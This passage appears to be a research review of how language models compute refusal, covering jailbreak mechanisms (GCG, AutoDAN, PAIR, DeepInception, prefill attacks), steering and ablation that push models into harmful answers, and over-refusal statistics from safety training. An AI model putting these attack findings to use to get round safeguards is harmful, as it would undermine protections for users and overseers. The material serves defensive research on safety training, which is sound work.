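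*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that little of a model's moral information affects whether it refuses. In the open model OLMo, the experimenters swapped activations between prompts along a growing number of directions that encode moral content. Swapping more directions had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction, the one for harm. Refusal in this model apparently does not use moral information that the model uses elsewhere, as a wrong-feature account would predict. However, the causal test covers only one model, and the unused information may not help with borderline requests.

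Weng and colleagues also found that harmless requests which models refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, which conflicts with the work on token positions. This suggests that some over-refusal begins with a mistake in recognition, and that connecting refusal more closely to recognition would preserve the mistake. The two teams read harm from different parts of the model, so both may be right about different stages of the same process.

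### Amplifying recognition after disabling refusal

*Knowing without Acting* makes the strongest claim of separation, that a model can recognise harm without this having any effect on refusal. Its experimenters ran three models on harmful and harmless requests, first intact and then with certain attention heads disabled. They had picked out those heads as the ones responsible for refusal. The recognition axis is the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests in the disabled model. The execution axis is roughly

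v_R ≈ (harmful, intact − harmful, disabled) − (harmless, intact − harmless, disabled)

where each term is an average activation. The first bracket contains everything that the heads do on a harmful request. Subtracting the second removes effects that also occur on harmless requests, which should leave only refusal.

In early layers the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers they were about as unrelated as two random directions. The early result may come partly from the method. The same terms can be rearranged as

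v_R ≈ (harmful, intact − harmless, intact) − (harmful, disabled − harmless, disabled)

and the second bracket is close to the recognition axis itself. Suppose disabling the heads widens the gap between harmful and harmless requests from 3 to 4 units. The execution axis then comes out as 3 − 4 = −1, pointing against recognition, even if nothing in the model opposes it. The separation in deep layers has better support. *HARC* (2026), which computes its directions differently and proposes training that couples them, also finds that harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

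The main test kept the refusal heads disabled and amplified recognition by factors of up to 20. The answers to harmful requests became more explicit, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This shows that recognition has no route to refusal that bypasses those heads. It cannot show that recognition fails to cause refusal in a normal model, because the test disabled the heads that recognition would act through.

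A test on intact models is more informative. The experimenters added the recognition axis while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, half requests for stories or descriptions and half requests for instructions.

| Model | Prompts given a harmful reading | Share of those refused | Share answered darkly, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 94% | 6% |
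| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 10% | 90% |

In Mistral and Qwen, stronger recognition of harm nearly always led to refusal, so the two are closely connected in the unmodified models. The connection also showed when the experimenters subtracted only the recognition axis, which raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 44% to 98% in Mistral and from 18% to 94% in Qwen, but only from 2% to 24% in Llama.

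Llama is therefore the only one of the three models that fits the paper's title. Even Llama's lack of refusals is partly due to what the prompts asked for. One steered answer turned a cheerful story about a beagle into one about a snarling beast, and a model has no need to refuse to write a menacing story.

### Jailbreaks that weaken recognition

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that many jailbreaks weaken a model's recognition of harm as well as suppressing refusal, so recognition may not be a reliable basis for a patch. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average, the jailbreak vector, while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

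To see how much of the effect involved harm, they repeated the test after projecting the harm direction out of each vector. The table gives the average attack success rate for five of their seven models. Without steering, the rate would be 100%.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Vector without its harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
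| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Vectors from one type of jailbreak blocked nearly all the others, so different jailbreaks seem to shift activations in a similar way. Removing the harm component eliminated much of the protection in four of these models, so the vectors worked there largely by restoring the harm signal. MPT is a clear exception. Ball and colleagues add that a single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about harm, so some of the remaining protection could also involve harm.

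Ball and colleagues read harm at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues did, so token position can't explain their apparent conflict. But the two teams asked different questions about the harm signal. Suppose it is 4 for a plain harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and a jailbreak lowers it from 4 to 2.5. Ball and colleagues would count this drop as suppression. Zhao and colleagues would count the request as still recognised, since 2.5 is closer to 4 than to 0. A patch based on recognition could work against such a jailbreak, but it would need a lower threshold, which more borderline requests would cross.

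The size of the drop also did not predict which attacks worked best. One role-play jailbreak lowered Qwen's harm signal relatively little but still succeeded about 96% of the time. Weaker recognition therefore explains only part of these attacks' success.

Although this defence acts on activations, subtracting jailbreak vectors still lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. Ball and colleagues had not tuned the strength of the steering, so tuning it might reduce the loss. In Qwen, vectors from early or late layers gave much less protection than those from middle layers.

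He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more varied results in *JailbreakScope*. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer of five models and applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In the early layers, the probes classified most of the jailbreaks as harmless. In Llama-2-7B, they continued to classify DeepInception, which nests a request inside stories within stories, as harmless through the last layer. By the final layers, they classified AutoDAN and PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, as harmful.

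These probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harm. When He and colleagues translated two of their three probe directions into words, they found "Sure" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. The probes may therefore have measured whether the model was about to comply rather than whether it recognised harm. That would also help explain why the probes' readings correlated well (0.64 to 0.79) with the activity of attention heads that promote agreement or refusal.

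The activity of those heads still differs between attacks. He and colleagues scaled it so that 1 is each head's normal level, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and harmless requests for the agreement head. In Llama-2-7B, DeepInception lowered the refusal head to 0.10 and raised the agreement head to 1.00. GCG raised the agreement head to 0.98 but left the refusal head at 1.00, so agreement seems to have outweighed refusal without suppressing it. A patch that only strengthened recognition might do little against such an attack.

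### Signals that an attacker cannot reach

Some of the harm signal survives certain attacks because attention runs only backwards, so text at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. A string that GCG adds after a request leaves every activation within the request unchanged. It can still change the activations at the last token of the user's message, which comes after the string.

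Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for where in a prompt refusal begins. They took 40 pairs of similar questions, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, and copied activations from the harmful question into the model's processing of the harmless one. Copying triggered refusal most often at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect then weakened, before partly recovering at the end of the prompt. Some of the copied activations may have represented the topic of bombs rather than a decision to refuse, so the test doesn't cleanly separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse.

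Even so, a detector that reads activations across many tokens caught more than 85% of GCG attacks and more than 97% of AutoDAN attacks on three models, with a threshold that flagged 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Without it, the models had resisted between 3% and 56% of the AutoDAN attacks. This supports the token-position form of misplacement, since information that could have stopped these attacks was present earlier in the prompt. But Hu and colleagues added a detector without changing how the models refuse, so their result doesn't show that training models to base refusal on earlier positions would cost less.

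### Why a narrow patch fails to generalise

A patch can also add new features. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, then split the change in activations into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

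The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to the style of the prompt and acted on the main one:

- In layer 14, one direction responded to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical" and weakened the main direction in later layers.
- Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened it.
- A third responded when a prompt combined an imagined scenario with an instruction to begin the answer agreeably, as PAIR prompts often do.

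When Pan and colleagues removed the third direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other attacks. Its resistance to PAIR therefore depended on how those prompts were phrased. They then used another language model to reword harmful prompts to avoid the words that the main direction relied on. After fine-tuning on 160 examples of each attack, the model failed to refuse 5% of PAIR prompts but 30% of the reworded ones.

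The training data may explain why the model learned these features. The harmless half came from OR-Bench, whose prompts do not use jailbreak wrappers, so a wrapper in the training set almost always meant that the model should refuse. Including harmless prompts with the same wrappers should discourage this kind of shortcut.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found a similar limit across many more attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. On attack types in the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When they left one attack type out of the training data and tested on it, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only Ministral-8B had consistently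 better results. If different attacks succeed through different features, a patch that targets the features of one attack will miss others.

This is compatible with the finding that a vector from one jailbreak blocks the rest, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, which captures what jailbreaks have in common, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed. A shift that occurs in both successful and failed jailbreaks can't predict success, even if reversing it would block an attack.

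Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer models towards refusal, and report that this worked about as well as safety fine-tuning and didn't degrade capabilities. But they chose the settings that lowered MMLU scores least, and tested the steering on harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that steering resists jailbreaks with little loss of capability.

### What safety refusals share with "I don't know"

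Models also decline questions they cannot answer. If these refusals use some of the same features as safety refusals, a patch could affect both. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, one makes an unsafe request, and the other two are versions of these the model should answer. Subtracting the answerable versions gave one direction for "I don't know" refusals and another for safety refusals.

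At the layer where they were most alike, the safety direction and the "I don't know" direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Removing the safety direction at that layer would therefore also remove 49% to 63% of the squared length of the "I don't know" direction. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction lies along a common one, but this figure follows from the cosines and makes the overlap look larger, since even two perpendicular directions would score 71% by that measure.

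A classifier trained to detect safety refusals identified "I don't know" cases with 81% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on "I don't know" cases was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing and that later layers add the specific reason.

A patch that strengthens the shared part might therefore make a model decline factual questions it could have answered, which would look like lost knowledge on a test. An edit that weakens the shared part to reduce over-refusal might make the model invent details about people who don't exist. The changes in TruthfulQA scores after edits to the refusal direction fit these predictions.

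The risk probably doesn't extend to every kind of unanswerable question. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies problems that are impossible by construction, including ones in mathematics and coding. The direction for recognising that a problem is impossible had a cosine of only 0.087 with the safety refusal direction, so a safety edit should disturb this kind of recognition much less. Models rarely used refusal language for these problems, even when their activations showed that they had recognised the flaw. Recognition can therefore fail to lead to refusal for reasons unrelated to harm.

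Son and colleagues also trained models to make both kinds of refusal, one after the other. When safety training came first, the models refused unsafe requests well but lost much of their general capability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When safety training came second, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their capabilities. The order of training alone made a large difference to how much capability the models lost.

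## Can the way a patch is trained explain its cost?

A developer can change the cost of a patch without deliberately changing where the model represents safety, for example by changing the order of training, who writes the training answers, which loss to minimise or how refusals are worded. If better choices remove most of the cost, misplaced safety representations can explain at most what remains.

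### Whose answers the model learns from

A model trained on a weaker model's answers can pick up that model's weaknesses. Irpan and colleagues found an example when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Fine-tuning it on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%. In another run, they recorded Gemini's answers to questions without the user's opinion, then trained it to give the same answers when the opinion was included. After that training, it scored 89.1%.

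Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak experiments gave a less clear result. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 85% of borderline requests after training on responses from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 75.5% after training on its own. However, training on its own responses gave more protection, with 5.7% of attacks succeeding, compared with about 12.5% after training on its predecessor's. The researchers suggest that the predecessor may not have been outdated enough to do much harm.

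The style of the answers can matter as well as their quality. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on three existing sets of safety examples. They then had the same model reword the examples' reasoning and answers, and repeated the training on the reworded examples with the same settings. Before any of this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

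| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with the original examples. It also weakened the defence a little. On WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

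Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to the gap between the training text and what the model would normally write. But rewording can change more than style. DirectRefusal pairs its requests with short, fixed pieces of reasoning, and learning to reason briefly may by itself make a model worse at mathematics. The STAR-1 examples instead reason through a safety policy, and rewording them recovered only 3.4 points. Either way, the text of the training examples caused much of the loss, since the model and the training settings stayed the same.

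### Training on fresh attempts

Even answers recorded from the model itself go out of date as training changes the model. On-policy training avoids this by having the model generate new answers at every step.

Han and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same jailbreak pairs. Each pair consists of a plain harmful request, x, and the same request inside a jailbreak, x̃. Their ordinary fine-tuning follows Irpan and colleagues, so the model learns to give its recorded response to x when it sees x̃. In the on-policy version, the model in training, called the student, writes its own response y to x̃. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then scores each token of y as if it were responding to x:

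δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training lowers δ on average. Suppose the jailbreak leads the student to begin with "Sure", which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher sees the plain request and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01. Then δ = log(0.8/0.01) ≈ 4.4, and training strongly lowers the student's probability for the word. If both models give the next word a probability of 0.6, δ is zero and training does not push that probability up or down. Ordinary fine-tuning would still have a loss of −log 0.6 ≈ 0.5 on that word and would keep raising its probability.

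Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Their fixed attacks were jailbreaks written in advance. For the adaptive attacks, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, and gave each attacker up to 40 attempts per request. They measured capability on GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options), MATH-500 (500 difficult mathematics problems) and IFEval (tests of whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit).

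| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
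| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods gave similar protection against fixed attacks, but their effects on capability differed greatly in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its scores on GPQA and MATH-500 to single digits. On-policy training lowered its GPQA score by 5 points and its MATH-500 score by 2.

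The model scored 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%, so it must have failed to give a usable answer to most questions. Han and colleagues report that it refused far too much after fine-tuning, which would also help explain why no adaptive attack succeeded. The jailbreak training data contained only harmful requests, so nothing in it discouraged the model from refusing everything.

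Ordinary fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times higher than on-policy training did, and for gpt-oss-20b it made nine passes through the data, compared with five. Some of the collapse may therefore come from training too aggressively rather than from the source of the answers.

However, the learning rate probably doesn't explain all of it. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b still lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests after a single pass of ordinary fine-tuning at a fifth of the earlier learning rate. On-policy training kept it within about 7 points of its original scores. Recorded answers can also contain faults that are easy to miss. Some of the first answers recorded for the sycophancy experiment lacked the model's usual separate reasoning, and the model learned to skip its reasoning and collapsed, so the team removed them.

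On-policy training reduced the drop in benchmark scores overall, but a large part of the drop remained in some models. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and the MATH-500 loss was nearly as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B kept its science and mathematics scores but lost 16 points on IFEval.

### Where the training signal falls

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison between training on fixed data and on-policy training. Both methods used the same harmful and harmless requests, learning rate and number of passes. For the fixed data, each model wrote its answers in advance, with an instruction to refuse the harmful requests. In on-policy training, the model wrote new answers without such an instruction, and a frozen copy that did have safety instructions supplied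 the target probabilities at each token. On harmless requests, the copy's instructions encouraged it to help.

These are averages over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Fixed answers | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

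Training on fixed answers lowered capability scores by 3.5 points on average, while on-policy training lowered them by only 0.4. The difference came mostly from HumanEval, the coding test, where the on-policy models scored 8.7 points higher. On the other four tests, they scored about 1.6 points higher on average. Over-refusal improved less, since the on-policy models still refused ten times as many harmless requests as the original models. The training method may explain the loss of capability better than it explains over-refusal.

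Fu and colleagues offer an explanation for why fixed answers do more damage. On 500 harmful prompts, they compared the next-token probabilities of their smallest model with those of a copy that had safety instructions. The probabilities differed most within the first ten tokens of the answer, and the gap declined after about the thirtieth. The gap was especially large at words like "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting marks that begin a title.

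Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. In a 500-token answer, the ten tokens that mostly determine whether the model refuses make up 2% of the terms in the loss. The other 98% mainly train the model to reproduce particular wording, which could disturb how it writes and reasons elsewhere. On-policy training has little effect where student and teacher already agree, so most of its effect is on the tokens that matter for refusal.

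After on-policy training, the model's probabilities were closer to those of the copy with safety instructions, especially in the opening words. But Fu and colleagues had trained it to reduce nearly the same difference, so this is weak support for their account. Better evidence comes from attacks that supply the first words of the model's answer. After training on fixed answers, 14.3% of these attacks succeeded against a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 3.6% after on-policy training.

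The PAIR attack, however, succeeded more often against the on-policy version in three of the five models. Fu and colleagues also picked, from 30 candidates, the safety instructions that most often turned unsafe answers into safe ones, so some of the safety improvement may come from better instructions instead of the fresh answers.

### Does training on activations cost less?

Irpan and colleagues compared their usual method, which trains on outputs, with one that trains the model to match activations. Activation training uses the same pairs of prompts but minimises

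L = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(jailbreak prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the activation of the model in training. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching activations at every position made the model behave erratically. This is a useful comparison for the misplacement argument, since the pairs of prompts are the same and the training target moves from text to activations.

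For Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two tests of attacks and two of borderline requests, the results were:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Borderline requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Activation training led the model to refuse fewer borderline requests than output training did, but it also left more than six times as many attacks working. A service could match activation training's attack success rate of about 38% by sending a random 37% of its requests to the output-trained model and the rest to the original. That service would answer about 87% of borderline requests. The activation-trained model answered 88.3%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. On Gemini, activation training seems to have preserved more of these answers mostly because it blocked fewer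 attacks.

Results for an older open model, Gemma 2 27B, are more favourable to activation training. Activation training reduced attack success from 58% to 19% and raised the share of borderline requests answered from 84% to 85%. Output training reduced attack success to 10%, with 81% of borderline requests answered. Activation training therefore seems to protect this model without causing over-refusal, though the borderline tests had only 191 prompts, so the four-point difference between the methods is about eight answers. On Gemma 3 4B, activation training reduced attack success from 70% to 58%, while output training reduced it to 27%.

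Neither version included harmless requests in training, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. They chose each model's settings by a score that combined safety with helpfulness. Some milder settings for output training preserved more helpfulness but gave less protection, so the table shows only one of the trade-offs a developer could choose.

Their sycophancy experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that location determines the cost, because activation training and output training produced nearly the same behaviour at the same measured cost through different internal changes. Both raised Gemma 3 4B's resistance to users' wrong suggestions from 62% to between 73% and 74%, with no loss on MMLU. Activation training kept the activations for the two prompts close together, as intended, while output training moved them further apart.

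The team also tested location directly by training only the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B, again on sycophancy.

| Layers trained | Wrong suggestions resisted | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| All | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| Second half | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that training every layer worked better, because it did slightly better on their combined score. Training half the layers had smaller side effects, but this could be another case where the intervention was simply weaker. The result doesn't suggest that the later layers are a much better place to intervene, and it may not apply to refusal.

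### Removing the part of an update that does harm

A developer can also keep the safety data and change each training step. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a step that improves safety would also raise the loss on ordinary tasks, the developer can remove the part of the step that raises it.

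Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this by computing gradients on small samples of ordinary data. From these they obtain perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁, u₂ and so on, and subtract whatever part of the safety gradient g lies along them:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

Suppose a model has only two weights, its safety gradient is (3, −1), and its gradient for ordinary tasks, the utility gradient, is (0, 1). A step of size 0.1 against the safety gradient changes the weights by (−0.3, +0.1). The change to the second weight raises the loss on ordinary tasks by about 0.1. Projection removes that change and leaves a safety gradient of (3, 0), which keeps 90% of the immediate progress on safety.

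Suppose the safety gradient is instead (1, −3). It has the same length, but projection leaves only (1, 0), which keeps 10% of the progress. To protect ordinary tasks, the developer must accept either much slower safety training or a less safe model.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a version that projects only when the gradients conflict. With s for the safety gradient and r for the gradient on reasoning tasks, the rule is

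s′ = s − [min(0, s · r) / ‖r‖²] r

The rule would leave a safety gradient of (3, 1) unchanged because that step helps both goals, whereas the earlier method would cut it to (3, 0). Sun, Liu and colleagues note that severe conflict can remove most of the safety gradient, so they favour the reasoning examples that conflict with it least.

Projection can preserve a good deal of capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained two models for safety with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation. The table's safety scores come from StrongREJECT, which tests models on harmful requests. Higher scores are safer.

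| Model | Training | Safety score | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| | Standard | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| | With ordinary data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| | With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| | Standard | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| | With ordinary data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| | With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

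On Qwen, projection recovered almost all of the lost ability to follow instructions without making the model less safe on this test. On Llama, it recovered more than half, with a somewhat lower safety score. Mixing in 10,000 ordinary examples reduced safety much more in both models. With projection, the success rate of an improved form of GCG fell from 32% to 26% on the fine-tuned version of Qwen and from 54% to 24% on the preference-optimised version.

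But projection protects only the abilities that its reference data measures, and only approximately. Qwen's MMLU score was lower with projection than without it. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe their method as eliminating the loss of reasoning ability, but their proof covers only a first-order approximation of each training step's effect, which is accurate when steps are small. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 after training, compared with 92.8% before, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. When trained without projection or the selection of low-conflict examples, it scored 90.6% on MATH-500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench.

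Over-refusal also remained high. Sun, Liu and colleagues' model wrongly refused an average of 47.7% of the harmless prompts on three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. When they added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the rate fell to 22.3% and the average safety score dropped by only three points. This matches the effect of borderline examples in X-Boundary, and suggests that protecting mathematics and coding does little to teach a model which requests to answer.

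Conflict between gradients measures how entangled safety is with other abilities, but not where in the model the entanglement lies, because both methods treat the model's weights as one long vector. A gradient like (1, −3) could arise because refusal shares a feature with ordinary tasks, as the misplacement argument suggests. It could also arise because the training refusals have an unnatural style that pulls the model's writing away from normal. In that case, rewording them might change the gradient to something closer to (3, −1).

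Since the product s · r is a sum over all the weights, researchers could divide it by layer to find where the two kinds of training conflict. This would not show that another layer could control refusal with less conflict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also say that interference between gradients is only one source of the cost, and list the choice of data, the training objective and the optimiser settings among the others.

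### How the wording of refusals causes over-refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* tests one feature of the data very directly. A typical training refusal has a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. The experimenters trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety answers were written. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that each version answered was:

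| Safety answers in training | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%, and from 49% to 75% for Mistral-7B. The models became slightly more likely to answer harmful requests, but their resistance to jailbreaks was about the same. On four tests that included jailbreaks, Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 20% of prompts with reasons only and 21% with both the reasons and the stock statement.

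The wording had no consistent effect on capability. With reasons only, Llama's average over six tests was 0.8 points lower than with both parts, and Mistral's was 0.6 points higher. Over-refusal can therefore change a lot with little change in average capability.

Further experiments suggest that a repeated opening encourages the model to rely on surface cues, so that risky-looking words can trigger the opening out of habit. When the experimenters began each reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of XSTest prompts, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of prompts answered from 39% to 55%.

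To see which words had that effect, the experimenters removed words from harmless XSTest prompts and measured how much Llama's uncertainty about its first token changed. For the model trained on both parts, the most influential words were risky-sounding ones in 48 of 79 sampled prompts and reflected the meaning of the request in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, they reflected the meaning in 78.

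The team also attached the refusal statement only to training answers about one risky word at a time. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 88% to 72% for those containing "shoot", but only from 82% to 80% for those containing "kill". The effect sometimes spread to other topics, though. The model answered 42% of harmless requests about money, down from 60%, even when the statement accompanied a different word. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

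These results support the data explanation and resemble the keyword shortcuts in defended agents. They do not entirely exclude misplacement by token position, because a stock opening commits the model to refusing at its first word, and moving the statement to the end reduced over-refusal. The wording of the data may lead the model to commit too early.

However, wording has a similar effect without any training. The experimenters gave the base version of Llama a prompt containing five example conversations, two of which showed how to handle safety. The model answered 52% of harmless XSTest prompts when those two examples used a stock refusal followed by a reason, and 81% when they gave only the reason. The weights were identical in both cases, so the gap cannot be due to a difference in where safety training put refusal.

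## Does knowing where refusal is computed show where to fix it?

Training choices can change where a model computes refusal as well as the cost of a patch. But research on how models store facts suggests that where a model carries information can be a poor guide to the best place to change it. Finding where a model computes refusal may therefore not show a developer where to fix it. This matters for the misplacement argument because a safety representation counts as misplaced only if acting somewhere else would work better.

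### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters. They first located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, so that the model can no longer complete it. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability p returns:

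tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

For a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 before the noise and 0.001 after it. If restoring one group of layers raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect for that group would be 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

The team then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a layer should work best on the facts with the strongest tracing effects there. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

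One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact or strengthening it. It never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 3 units towards "Seattle" to the residual stream, and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 units towards "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", even though layer 6 never stored the original fact. Tracing where a model carries information therefore doesn't tell an editor where a change will have the desired effect.

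Successfully changing a behaviour by editing one location is also weak evidence that the behaviour comes from there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones and added a steering vector to each. This improved the model's answers more than steering 16 random heads did.

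They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, instead of computing a vector from average activations. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Even among single heads, 5 of the 24 they tried at random worked equally well. The chosen heads' original advantage came largely from how they had computed the edits.

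### When the location does matter

How well an edit works depends partly on how researchers locate the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they trained only the components that causal tracing and similar methods picked out, the edits were often no better than those from training the whole model. Edits to the MLP layers that look up the fact, before later components turn it into an answer, worked better. They had fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers made the question multiple choice or tried to restore the old facts with further training.

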